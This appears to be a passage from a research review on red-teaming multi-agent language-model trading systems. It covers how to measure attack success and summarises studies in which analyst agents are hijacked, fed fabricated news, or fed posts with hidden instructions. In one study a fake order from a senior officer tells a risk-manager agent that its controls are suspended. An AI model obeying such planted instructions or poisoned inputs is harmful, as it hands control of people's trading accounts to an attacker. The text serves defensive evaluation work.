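ASR = open decisions that become the target under attack / all open decisions

A decision is open if the clean run did not already produce the attacker's target decision. For example, if the attacker wants a SELL, a day on which the system sells without the attack is not open. The following ten days are invented.

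| Day | Clean run | Attacked run | Open to a SELL attack? | Becomes SELL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BUY | SELL | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | SELL | SELL | No | – |
| 3 | HOLD | SELL | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | BUY | HOLD | Yes | No |
| 5 | SELL | SELL | No | – |
| 6 | SELL | HOLD | No | – |
| 7 | BUY | SELL | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | HOLD | HOLD | Yes | No |
| 9 | SELL | SELL | No | – |
| 10 | SELL | SELL | No | – |

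Three of the five open decisions become SELL, so the ASR is 60%. Dividing the same three successes by all ten days gives 30%. Both calculations are valid, so one system's 60% and another's 30% could come from identical results.

Wang and Saxena also count successes differently. Their main evaluation counts any change in the action or quantity as a success, whatever its direction. By that rule the attack succeeds on days 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, for an ASR of 50%, even though on day 6 it stopped a sale that the attacker wanted. The stricter definition errs the other way by counting day 4 as a failure, although the attacker prevented a purchase. Such cases occurred in one set of Wang and Saxena's attacks, where 69 of the 543 changed decisions did not match the intended action, and 60 of those were planned purchases that bad news had turned into a HOLD.

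A tester should therefore publish the full table of clean and attacked decisions, or at least the counts. Counts also show when a success rate is based on very few cases. In the study by Na and colleagues, one attack had a 100% success rate on Microsoft shares, but only three days were eligible for it.

The change in the rate of the target decision avoids the problem of open days by using all of them:

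change in target rate = share of attacked decisions that match the target - share of clean decisions that match it

In the example, the attack adds three SELL decisions and removes one, so SELL decisions rise from five in ten to seven in ten, a change of 20 percentage points. Na and colleagues report this measure alongside the ASR because clean decisions differed so much between their systems. Some of their values are negative, meaning the attack made the decision it targeted less common, which an ASR can never show.

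If the system produces a numerical signal, the tester can detect an effect before it reaches the label:

signal shift = average of (attacked signal - clean signal)

Sua and colleagues measure the average shift for both the individual analyst and the agent that combines the reports, which shows where an attack weakens. Positive and negative shifts can cancel out in this average, so the test should also report the average absolute shift.

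For position size, a convenient scale is the largest position the system allows:

change in position = (position after the attacked decision - position after the clean decision) / position limit

About one in twenty of the successes in Wang and Saxena's main evaluation changed only the quantity.

Financial loss is the difference in what the account is worth at the end:

loss = final value in the clean run - final value in the attacked run

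The tester can change one decision at a time to isolate its effect, or attack every day to capture how one trade limits the next. Either way, the ASR can be a poor guide to the loss. Na and colleagues changed single decisions in an account that started with $100,000. One attack, on the agent with the final say, succeeded on 97.2% of open decisions, but the median successful attack changed the account's final value by $0. For instance, a BUY does nothing if the account is already fully invested. Their backtest left out trading costs, which matter most when an attack causes many extra trades.

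The loss also depends on how the market moves. Wang and Saxena fed an agent false good news every day for two months, in separate tests on six stocks. The $10,000 accounts ended with an average of $1,309 more than in the clean runs, largely because one stock rose sharply, but their worst fall from a peak was an average of 7.9 percentage points deeper. An attack that makes money has still taken control of the account, so the tester should record the extra risk as well as the loss.

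### Repeat runs at temperature 0

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but small differences in rounding and in how a server groups requests can still change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature 0 did not remove the variation. One agent solved 31% of tasks at its usual temperature but only 20% at 0. The test should therefore run the trading system at the temperature its operator uses.

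A model's wording can vary between runs without changing the trade. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0. Yet in Wang and Saxena's test, a trading agent using the same model at temperature 0.1 repeated its clean decisions 150 times and never changed its order. Longer pipelines seem less stable. Na and colleagues ran 31 attack settings three times each at temperature 0, and the attack success rate differed by an average of 4.2 points between repeats. Some of that difference came from the random selection of news items to falsify.

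The tester can measure this noise in a particular system by running the clean version twice and applying the ASR formula as if the second run were an attack. If 4% of open decisions become SELL without a hostile agent, an ASR of 6% is only weak evidence that the hostile agent changed decisions.

Repeats make the estimate for each decision more precise, but they do not add new decisions. One of Wang and Saxena's false stories succeeded in all ten repeats on all 15 stocks. They treat the 15 stocks as the independent cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for the success rate. Treating all 150 runs as independent would have raised the lower end to almost 98%.

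### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether high stated confidence raises the ASR from 20% to 35%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. That means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With p1 and p2 as the two success rates and p as their average, the number of independent open decisions per condition is:

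n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 - p)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2))]² / (p1 - p2)²

Here p is 0.275. The two terms in the bracket are 1.24 and 0.52, and the squared difference is 0.0225, which gives about 138 decisions per condition. Distinguishing 20% from 25% would take about 1,094 decisions per condition, so a small test provides little evidence about a difference of a few percentage points.

Only open decisions count towards the 138. If half of all decisions are open, the tester needs 276 stock-days. One system tested by Na and colleagues already chose BUY so often that only 45 of its 297 decisions were open to a BUY attack. At that rate, a tester would need more than 900 stock-days.

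Those figures assume that each condition is tested on different decisions. Pairing, or running both conditions on the same stocks and days, usually reduces the number of decisions needed. Suppose 15% of decisions change under both low and high confidence, 5% only under low and 20% only under high. The success rates are still 20% and 35%, but about 85 decisions, each run under both conditions, are now enough. The reduction comes from decisions that respond the same way to both attacks. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the tester would need about 141 decisions.

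The standard test for such pairs is McNemar's, which compares the number of decisions that succeed only under one condition with the number that succeed only under the other. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that this test treats each outcome as fixed and so does not measure how much outcomes vary between repeat runs. The study therefore repeated some of its runs.

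Correlation between decisions usually increases the sample size needed. Five technology stocks may all respond to the same news on a given day, and an analyst reading quarterly accounts may send the same signal for weeks. For groups of m decisions with a correlation of r between any two, a common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m - 1)r. With five stocks a day and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so 138 decisions become 304. Choosing days far apart reduces the correlation between days. If the days are consecutive, the tester can treat each week as one unit when calculating uncertainty. Na and colleagues note that neighbouring days can be correlated, but their tests comparing attacks treat every stock-day as independent, so their borderline results are less certain than they appear.

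### When the model already knows the prices

A test on past data can also suffer from look-ahead bias, because the model may have learned during training what happened next. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that language models can recall past S&P 500 prices exactly. If the manager remembers that a stock doubled within a month, it may reject a hostile SELL that would have worked on an unfamiliar stock, and the system will look more robust than it is. Remembering a crash could make the manager more likely to accept the SELL, so the system would look less robust than it is. Comparing clean and attacked runs does not cancel this bias, because the memory can change how the manager responds to the hostile signal.

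Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, found that only 26.8% of 164 papers on language models in finance acknowledged look-ahead bias. They note that later information can also enter through documents the system looks up during the test. Filtering by publication date is not enough, because publishers edit old pages and search engines rank them using later information. Copies saved during the period being tested are safer.

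The best protection against a model's memory is to test on days after its training data ends, as Na and colleagues did with prices from January to March 2026. The tester should leave a margin, because the stated end date may be wrong. Kong and colleagues cite cases in which models had information about events after the stated date, while *FINCOSMOS* (2026) reports that a model's knowledge can also end months earlier than its vendor says. Sua and colleagues tested a single month, November 2021, and gave the agents only information available on each day, but the model could still use anything it had learned about that period in training.

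If recent data are too scarce, the tester can hide stock names and dates, which *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes as testing whether "blindfolded" models can still trade. This is easy when the manager sees little more than signals and confidences. But it also removes legitimate knowledge of the company, and the model may still recognize a stock from a distinctive price history. The tester can also compare attacks on days before and after the end of training, but *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) warns that such a comparison cannot by itself separate leaked knowledge from skill. In an attack test, the market may also have changed between the two periods, leaving more or fewer decisions close to the threshold.

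## What tests on AI trading systems have found

Researchers have attacked AI trading systems in four published studies. Na and colleagues rewrote one agent's instructions in some tests and poisoned what an agent read in others. Sua and colleagues only poisoned what agents read, as did Wang and Saxena. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, mostly tampered with parts inside the system, such as its record of holdings. None of the four studies added a new member to a panel, so the closest evidence on a hostile agent is Na and colleagues' compromised analyst, which replaces an honest one.

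| Study | What the attacker controls | System under attack | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | One agent's instructions, or a tenth of the articles or posts that an analyst reads | Three analysts combined in four ways, and a longer chain of agents | How often the decision became the attacker's target |
| Sua and colleagues | Fake posts read by the social-media analyst | Three analysts and one or more coordinators | How far the forecast moved |
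| Wang and Saxena | One false news item | One agent and three pipelines | How often the action changed at all |
| Yan and colleagues | News, tool replies, instructions, memory or position records | Two designs that do not use a panel | Changes in return and risk |

### One hijacked analyst and four ways of combining

Na and colleagues tested four designs with the same three analysts. The market analyst studies prices, the social analyst reads Reddit posts and the news analyst reads articles. The test covered Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin on the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026, giving 305 decisions per setting.

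In the voting design, the decision is the label that at least two of the three analysts choose. In the central design, one decision agent reads and averages the three reports. The sequential design passes reports from one agent to the next before the decision. In the peer-revision design, each analyst rewrites its report after reading the other two, and the system then averages the revised reports.

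The researchers attacked one analyst at a time. They hijacked the market analyst by changing its objective, so that it argued for the attacker's target regardless of the evidence. They left the other two analysts' instructions unchanged and poisoned their input instead, replacing one in ten of the news analyst's articles with a fabricated story and adding hidden instructions to the end of one in ten of the social analyst's posts. The table shows the attack success rate on open decisions, those where the run without an attack had not already produced the target.

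| Model | Target | Attacked analyst | Vote | Peer revision | Sequence | Central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SELL | Market (hijacked) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | SELL | News (poisoned input) | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | SELL | Social (poisoned input) | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | BUY | Market (hijacked) | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
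| GPT-4.1 | BUY | News (poisoned input) | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | BUY | Social (poisoned input) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | SELL | Market (hijacked) | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | SELL | News (poisoned input) | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | SELL | Social (poisoned input) | 11.3% | 15.5% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | BUY | Market (hijacked) | 68.2% | 40.4% | 51.8% | 93.9% |
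| Qwen3-235B | BUY | News (poisoned input) | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | BUY | Social (poisoned input) | 68.6% | 85.7% | 65.5% | 86.0% |

The gap is widest in the first row, for GPT-4.1. One hijacked analyst forced a SELL on more than half of the open decisions when a central agent combined the reports, but only once in 304 decisions under the vote.

A simple average would have been even easier to move than the central agent was. If two analysts report 0 and the hijacked one reports -1, the mean is -0.33, far below the SELL threshold of -0.05 used in the earlier calculations. So either the hijacked analyst did not always recommend selling, or the decision agent did not simply average the analysts' reports.

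### Why the vote failed against a false BUY

With GPT-4.1, the voting panel was almost immune to attacks aimed at a SELL decision, but it was the weakest of the four designs against poisoned news and posts aimed at a BUY decision. Testing only SELL attacks would therefore overstate how well voting protects a panel.

The difference comes from the honest analysts' own votes. On 44.6% of the days open to a BUY attack, at least one honest analyst was already voting BUY, so the poisoned analyst's vote completed a majority of two. The false news succeeded at almost the same rate, 44.2%. In clean runs the voting panel chose HOLD on 293 of 305 asset-days, but many of those HOLDs were one vote short of a BUY, and very few can have been one vote short of a SELL.

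Results for individual assets fit this explanation. An attacker does best by pushing a stock in the direction the panel already leans. False news forced a BUY under the vote on 76.4% of open days for Nvidia and 68.9% for Microsoft, but on only 19.7% for Tesla and 8.2% for Bitcoin. In a separate test of a longer chain of agents, the clean system bought Nvidia and Microsoft on most days and never bought Tesla.

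When the researchers poisoned two of the three analysts, the success rate against the vote rose to 68.7%. Na and colleagues read this as a threshold effect, in which a vote protects the system until the attacker controls a majority. The threshold is less sharp than that suggests, because feeding an analyst false material did not fully control its vote. Two fully controlled analysts would have succeeded every time, since two votes out of three decide the outcome, but on nearly a third of the days at least one of the poisoned analysts did not vote BUY.

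The hijacked market analyst forced a BUY on 61.6% of days under the central agent but on only 9.5% under the vote. Hijacking a second analyst raised the rate under the vote only to 12.9%, and Na and colleagues infer that hijacked analysts did not reliably vote for the target. One possible explanation for the gap is that the market analyst's report favoured buying strongly enough to sway the central agent, which read the whole text, while its formal label often stayed at HOLD. The vote counted only the label, so the rest of the report would not have affected it.

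### Different results on Qwen

The ranking of the designs on GPT-4.1 did not fully hold on Qwen3-235B. The central agent was again the easiest to push towards SELL with a hijacked market analyst, but the rate was 11.5% instead of 55.7%. False news succeeded most often against peer revision, which had resisted it better than the sequence or the central agent on GPT-4.1. Na and colleagues suggest that the analysts spread the false report while revising their own reports, a step meant to correct errors.

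The BUY results on Qwen rest on few cases, though they look alarming. Qwen's clean systems already chose BUY on 65% to 85% of asset-days, depending on the design, which left only 45 to 106 decisions open to a BUY attack. The success rate can also mislead. Under peer revision, the hijacked market analyst turned 40.4% of the roughly 48 open decisions, or about 19, into BUYs. But the overall share of BUY decisions fell, so the attack must have removed more existing BUYs than it created.

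Na and colleagues also gave the same material to a single agent. On GPT-4.1, the three BUY attacks succeeded against it 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 29.1% for peer revision, the most resistant panel, and 48.1% for the sequence, the least resistant. On Qwen, the rate was 87.9% for the single agent and between 60.1% and 82.2% for the panels. Every panel therefore did better than a lone agent on average, though the central agent on Qwen did only slightly better. The comparison somewhat favours the panels because one of the three attacks hijacks an agent's objective, which amounts to hijacking the decision itself when there is only one agent.

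### A score for how much of a signal survives

Na and colleagues summarise their ordering of the designs in a formula, the Adversarial Signal Preservation Score:

score = (1 - p)/(1 + k)

Here k is the number of steps that combine or revise the reports before the final decision, and p is 1 if the design uses voting and 0 otherwise. The central agent reads every report at once, so k is 0 and the score is 1. The sequence has one such step and scores 1/2, and peer revision has two and scores 1/3. The vote scores 0 for any k. A higher score is supposed to mean that more of a false signal reaches the decision.

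The formula assumes that each extra step dilutes a false report and that a vote discards it entirely. The first assumption fails when an agent trusts a false report and restates it, as seems to have happened with peer revision on Qwen. The second fails when honest analysts split, as they did over BUY on GPT-4.1. A score between 0 and 1 also cannot describe an attack that backfires and makes its target decision less common.

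The researchers devised the score after seeing the results, and they present it as a rough guide. Across the four designs, its correlation with the average success rate is 0.85 on GPT-4.1 and 0.88 on Qwen. But four points can correlate this strongly by chance, particularly when someone has chosen the formula to fit them. Across all 240 combinations of model, attack, target, design and asset, the rank correlation is only 0.18. It is 0.59 for SELL attacks on GPT-4.1 and practically zero for SELL attacks on Qwen.

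The score also does not include the number of analysts or their stated confidence. A low score therefore shows only that a system has several stages or takes a vote, not that it is robust. For a voting panel, a much better predictor of robustness is how many of the decisions made without an attack would change if one vote were different, as a share of the total. An operator can calculate this from the logs.

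### How a false belief shrinks on its way to the decision

Sua and colleagues measured how far an attack moved the forecast, whereas a success rate records only whether the label changed. They measured the shift first at the social analyst and then at the coordinator, which serves as the portfolio manager. The attacker wrote only negative posts about Apple, which made up between 15% and 75% of the posts the social analyst read, depending on the test. The attacker did not compromise any agent, and the fundamentals and news analysts received genuine information.

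On GPT-4o-mini, the social analyst's average forecast fell by 0.78 when 15% of the posts were fake and by 1.41 when 75% were. The coordinator's average forecast fell by 0.41 and 0.59. Sua and colleagues fairly describe this as partial damping by the two honest analysts, but a plain average would have damped the change more. If one of three forecasts moves and the others don't, their mean moves a third as much. The coordinator's forecast moved 53% as much in the first case and 42% as much in the second, so the coordinator seems to have given the social analyst more than equal weight.

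When the attacker chose bullish or bearish posts at random, however, the coordinator's average forecast moved further than the analyst's at every level of poisoning. At 75% poisoning, the analyst's forecast moved by 0.28 and the coordinator's by 0.36. These effects are small, but they are evidence against the idea that a coordinator reduces any distortion that reaches it.

The researchers then compared several designs under the all-negative attack. The single agent reads everything itself. In the "two coordinators" design, two agents confer and then decide together. In the bull and bear design, one coordinator looks only for reasons to buy and the other only for reasons to sell, and a final agent combines their views. In triangulation, three coordinators each focus on a different pair of analysts, and the final agent's instructions encourage it to discount outliers and favor agreement. The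 table shows how far the final forecast moved and, in the last column, how many percentage points the attack took off the month's return.

| Design | Shift, 15% fake posts (GPT-4o-mini) | Shift, 75% fake posts (GPT-4o-mini) | Shift, 75% fake posts (Qwen2.5-7B) | Change in return, 75% fake posts (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | -1.15 | -1.39 | -1.86 | -5.4 |
| One coordinator | -0.41 | -0.59 | -0.87 | -4.4 |
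| Two coordinators | -0.28 | -0.48 | -0.88 | -1.4 |
| Bull and bear | -0.40 | -0.59 | -0.37 | -1.3 |
| Triangulation | -0.31 | -0.40 | -0.33 | -0.8 |

The single agent is clearly the worst on both models. Sua and colleagues present the last two designs as defences, but the evidence for them is uneven. On GPT-4o-mini, the bull and bear design's forecast shifted about as much as the plain coordinator's, and its fusing step seems to have added to the problem. With 15% fake posts, the bullish coordinator's forecast fell by 0.14 and the bearish one's by 0.04, but the fused forecast fell by 0.40. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same design more than halved the shift. The two coordinators that confer helped on GPT-4o-mini but not on Qwen.

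Triangulation reduced the shift on both models, though probably not by discounting outliers. With 15% fake posts on GPT-4o-mini, the three coordinators moved by -0.37, -0.52 and -0.03. The fused forecast moved by -0.31, which is the average of the three. At higher levels of poisoning, it moved slightly less than the average. Most of the benefit seems to come from the third coordinator, which compares news with fundamentals and so uses little of the poisoned analyst's output. A designer could get much of that protection by keeping the exposed source out of part of the system, without asking a language model to detect outliers.

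Sua and colleagues also tested TradingAgents for comparison, and it reduced the attack's effect the most. Its final forecast fell by 0.25 when 15% of posts were fake and by only 0.15 when 75% were, even though its social analyst's output shifted almost as much as that of the social analyst in the plain design.

These results come from one stock in one month, November 2021, with five runs per setting. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, are small and older. Sua and colleagues argue that testing more stocks and months would narrow the uncertainty without changing how the false belief spreads. That is doubtful, because Na and colleagues' results for the same attack on the same design ranged from 8.2% to 76.4% depending on the asset.

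### Four systems given the same false news

Wang and Saxena gave identical false news to a single agent and to three pipelines that each end in the same trader. In the sequential pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the aggregator pipeline, fundamental, technical and sentiment analysts report to an aggregator, which writes a summary for the trader. In the debate pipeline, three analysts form their own views and discuss them over two rounds, and the trader then reads the whole discussion.

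Again, the attacker did not compromise any agent. The test ran each pipeline under attack 200 times, with five repeats for each combination of eight stocks and five kinds of false news.

| False news | Single agent | Sequence | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A change of mood, without facts | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A few selected indicators | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
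| A fake panel of indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| One claim from several apparent sources | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| Average | 75% | 28% | 9% | 74% |
| Average against each pipeline's own clean decisions | – | 31% | 9.5% | 83.5% |

The analysts did not filter out the false story in any of the pipelines, and it appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent in every run. In the sequence and the aggregator design, it reached the trader as a hedged summary, which the trader usually declined to act on. In the debate, the analysts' discussion led to apparent agreement, and the trader acted on that agreement. Wang and Saxena did not isolate this mechanism, for example by removing the discussion rounds. But one kind of false news, selected indicators, succeeded in 88% of runs with debate, compared with 62% with a single agent.

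A version of the attack tailored to the debate added a false claim that analysts had unanimously agreed to sell. This raised the success rate from 97% to 100% against the debate and from 83% to 100% against the single agent. The plain attack already succeeded so often against the debate that an attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing the design.

The aggregator's 9% deserves some caution. In clean runs, only one of the eight stocks produced a trade, so a successful attack usually meant turning a HOLD into a trade. A pipeline that rarely trades will do well on such a test. Wang and Saxena found that the aggregator design traded as often as the single agent without an attack, but one trade in eight is too few to reveal a modest difference. A pipeline that did not react to any startling news, true or false, would score equally well. An operator who wants the system to react to real events,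 such as a chief executive's arrest, needs to test that too.

The false item also carried an explicit adversarial label, as in most of Wang and Saxena's tests. Such a label may lead an analyst to warn the aggregator about the item, so the pipelines might do worse against unlabeled news, as most single agents did against the blended form.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The main results of two studies appear to conflict. Na and colleagues found that a design with one agent in the middle was the easiest to push towards SELL on GPT-4.1, at 55.7%, while Wang and Saxena found that such a design was by far the safest, at 9%.

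Most of the conflict disappears when similar attacks are compared. The 55.7% comes from a test with a hijacked analyst, which Wang and Saxena did not run. When Na and colleagues poisoned the news, their central agent sold on 5.6% of open decisions and bought on 23.6%, both closer to 9% than to 55.7%. A central agent may be better at rejecting a false story passed on by an honest analyst than at rejecting a hijacked analyst's report that argues throughout for the attacker's target.

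The designs also differ more than their diagrams show. Na and colleagues' central agent makes the decision itself, whereas Wang and Saxena's aggregator writes a summary for a separate trader, which can still decline to act. Na and colleagues poisoned one analyst's source at a time, but all three of Wang and Saxena's analysts read the same poisoned feed. The aggregator did well even though the shared feed made its task harder in this respect.

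The studies also use different success criteria and baselines. Na and colleagues count only decisions that become the attacker's target, whereas Wang and Saxena count any change of action. The choice of baseline matters little for the aggregator. Comparing its decisions with those it makes when not under attack, instead of with the single agent's, raises the attack success rate only to 9.5%.

The studies use "debate" less consistently than any other term. In Wang and Saxena's version, three analysts try to reach a view together, and this gave no protection. The closest design in Na and colleagues' study, peer revision, had the lowest average success rate for BUY attacks on GPT-4.1 but the highest rate for false bearish news on Qwen. In TradingAgents, one researcher has to argue for buying and another for selling, and Sua and colleagues found that its final forecast shifted least. Assigning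 an agent to disagree may help because an open discussion can end with every agent adopting the false story. But the three studies use different models and measures, and the bull and bear coordinators, which also assign opposing views, did little to protect the forecast on GPT-4o-mini. No study has directly compared the two kinds of debate.

The studies agree closely that a small amount of false content produces most of the effect. In Sua and colleagues' test, five times as many fake posts did not quite double the social analyst's shift. When Na and colleagues raised the share of false articles from 10% to 80% in a longer chain of agents, the success rate of a BUY attack rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%. Wang and Saxena placed one false story among as many as 240 other headlines, and a single agent still changed its decision every time. A filter that removes most of the false content may therefore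 reduce the risk by a much smaller proportion.

Newer models could change these rates, though the limited evidence is not encouraging. Wang and Saxena ran five of their strongest attacks on single agents. The attacks succeeded in 65% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 44% on GPT-4o and 45% on GPT-5, a later reasoning model. They did not repeat the pipeline tests on GPT-5.

### Attacks that bypass the analysts

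The longer chain in Na and colleagues' study is modeled on TradingAgents, with a risk manager making the final decision. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers attacked one role at a time, either by poisoning an analyst's input or by compromising a later agent. The last two columns of the table show how the attacks affected an account that started with $100,000.

| Point of attack | SELL success rate | BUY success rate | Average change in final value, per attempt | Median change, per success |
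|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst's articles | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 | $0 |
| Social analyst's posts | 29.8% | 24.0% | -$30 | $0 |
| Researcher's instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% | -$60 | $0 |
| Trader's instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 | -$85 |
| Risk manager's input | 95.5% | 98.9% | -$43 | $0 |

The attack on the risk manager put a fake order from a senior officer at the top of the agent's input, saying that the normal controls were suspended. It nearly always worked. Na and colleagues do not conclude that risk managers are especially easy to deceive, because this attack combined a direct override with control over the last agent in the chain. Their concern is a design in which the agent that enforces safety also makes the final decision, leaving nothing to catch its mistakes.

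The trader acts one step earlier and was the hardest to exploit, with attack success rates of 18.0% and 13.8%. An uncompromised risk manager may have rejected many of the trader's proposals, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Unlike the other attacks, this one aimed to reverse the clean system's decision, so days when that system chose HOLD did not count. The success rates therefore reflect differences between the attack scenarios as well as the roles, and cannot show which role is weakest.

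In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues tested one agent that chooses its own steps and one that follows fixed stages, giving each $5,000 to trade about 100 US stocks over one October. When they falsified the second agent's record of current holdings so that it always appeared to own a stock, it kept selling shares it did not have and lost 61% of its money. Reversing the directional cues in the first agent's instructions cut its return from 7.8% to 0.9% and raised its number of trades from 47 to 391. These attacks require access to the operator's own files or software, which someone who can only post false news does not have. An attacker with that access does not need to persuade a panel of agents.

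### Changed decisions and lost money

In Na and colleagues' table, an attack's success rate is a poor indicator of the damage it does. The attack on the risk manager succeeded about twice as often as the attack on the researcher, averaged over the two targets, but cost less per attempt. The attack on the trader typically lost $85, but a few very profitable days made its average result a gain.

Many changed decisions led to no trade, and the averages combine BUY and SELL attacks. In a rising market, a forced purchase gains about as much as a forced sale misses. The two partly cancel, so the average can be near zero even when there are large changes in both directions.

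Each of those figures covers a single changed decision. Na and colleagues also ran two of the BUY attacks for the whole quarter against the four panel designs on GPT-4.1, and compared the returns with those from buying and holding the same assets.

| Design | Lead over buy-and-hold, clean | With false news articles | With poisoned social posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | +12.3 points | +0.3 | -0.1 |
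| Peer revision | +6.3 points | +3.1 | -0.2 |
| Central agent | +5.4 points | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| Sequence | +4.6 points | -0.4 | +0.3 |

The voting panel had the best result without an attack, but it lost nearly all of its lead when attacked. In the run without an attack, it chose BUY on only 11 of 305 asset-days, so its accounts probably spent much of the quarter in cash. A panel that stays in cash can beat buy-and-hold by 12 points only if the assets fall, and an attack that forces it to buy removes that advantage.

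This comparison also qualifies the finding that changed decisions and losses are unrelated. Under the false-news attack, the designs rank in the same order by success rate and by money lost: peer revision, central agent, sequence, vote. Under the poisoned posts, the two rankings differ, and the central agent loses the least despite a higher success rate than peer revision. Four designs are too few to establish a rule, but the success rate may be more informative for comparing designs under one attack than for comparing very different attacks on one design.

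Wang and Saxena's backtest of a single agent gave results consistent with the single-decision figures. One false story left the $10,000 accounts better off by an average of $30 after bullish news and $125 after bearish news. Repeating the bearish story every day cost an average of $309. But each successful bullish injection made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power, half of which was borrowed, in a direction the attacker had chosen. If the market had moved sharply the other way, the loss could have been many times larger.

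Risk-adjusted measures can also mislead. The Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by volatility, is very unstable over a single month. In Sua and colleagues' test of TradingAgents, the attack with 15% fake posts raised the annualised Sharpe ratio by 7.8 while lowering the month's return by 2.1 percentage points, because the system took less risk. Yan and colleagues found the opposite, a higher return with more risk. Hiding one holding from their first agent made it buy the same stock repeatedly, and its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%. Its largest position also grew from 39% of the portfolio to 63%, so a fall in one stock would have done far more harm.

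## How a language-model manager responds to confident signals

When a coordinator uses a formula, anyone can look up the weight it gives each analyst. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a system whose analysts are language models but whose coordinator is ordinary software. The sentiment analyst's score has a nominal coefficient of 0.15 in the composite that sets the stock weights. Alarming wording from the analyst can't change that coefficient, because only the accepted fields can affect the portfolio.

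A manager that is a language model has no such coefficient. It bases its decision on everything in its prompt, so an analyst's influence can depend on how its report is worded, what expertise it claims, how much detail it gives, where it appears in the prompt and whether other reports repeat it. A weight measured on one set of reports may not hold for the next. For example, the coordinator that Sua and colleagues tested passed on a smaller share of the social analyst's shift at the highest level of poisoning than at the lowest.

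An analyst agent can express confidence in a report by attaching a number, such as 95%, by writing that a stock "will" fall instead of "may" fall, or by giving an argument that seems to justify certainty. An attacker can fake all three, but they need separate tests because software can easily delete a number but cannot easily remove tone or an argument from prose.

### The number by itself

Researchers have tested the effect of the confidence score itself least. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two language models debated questions about cause and effect, and both tended to find more confident arguments more persuasive. The result does not show whether the models responded to the confidence score or to better arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) compares debates in which agents can and cannot see one another's confidence scores, with everything else kept the same. This isolates the effect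 of showing honestly reported scores, but does not measure the effect of a false one.

*OpenPM* (2026) uses a setup closer to a trading panel, saving the output of six analysts and replaying it through different portfolio constructors, the components that choose the holdings. When the analysts ran on GPT-5, the events analyst gave Intel a signal of +0.9 with a confidence of 0.9, the technical analyst gave it +0.5, and Intel ranked second of fifty stocks. When they ran on a DeepSeek model, the technical analyst gave it -0.3, the events analyst was less confident, and Intel ranked seventh. Because the signals and confidence changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects on Intel's rank.

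*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore confidence scores or use them badly, even when the scores are accurate. The paper therefore uses rewards to train agents to report accurate scores from 0 to 10 and to use other agents' scores. This training could help a panel of honest agents, but it could also make a hostile agent more effective, because a model that has learned to trust a score of 10 may do so even when the score is false.

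### Whether honest confidence means anything

Confidence is calibrated if claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If honest analysts were well calibrated, a manager that ignored their confidence would lose useful information.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting votes by stated confidence gave better results than counting them equally. The votes were 16 answers per prompt from GPT-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Scores from 0 to 10 worked better than verbal levels such as "moderately confident". The paper takes this as a sign that the scores rank answers usefully, not that they are calibrated. All the answers came from one honest model, so the test did not include a hostile agent, which would report 10 every time.

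Discussion can make confidence less informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose by 5.54 points in discussions that ended in a correct answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended in a wrong one. When the answer was wrong, final confidence was still near 90%. In *CRAwDAD*, neither model ever reported confidence below 60%. A hostile agent reporting 95% confidence would hardly stand out on such panels, and a filter that rejected high confidence would also reject many honest reports.

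The manager's own confidence is no better as a warning that it will be misled. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured the probability that a model assigned to each answer before and after it saw a wrong one. When the model abandoned a correct answer, the probability it assigned to the wrong answer rose from an average of 0.06 to about 0.85. The model's initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change.

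### Arguments, sources and repetition

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of supporting arguments more directly. Three copies of the same small model debated questions on knowledge, values and safety. The researchers then showed an agent either the other agents' answers without the reasoning or their reasoning without the line stating the answer. The reasoning had more influence than the answer alone, though the effects varied between models.

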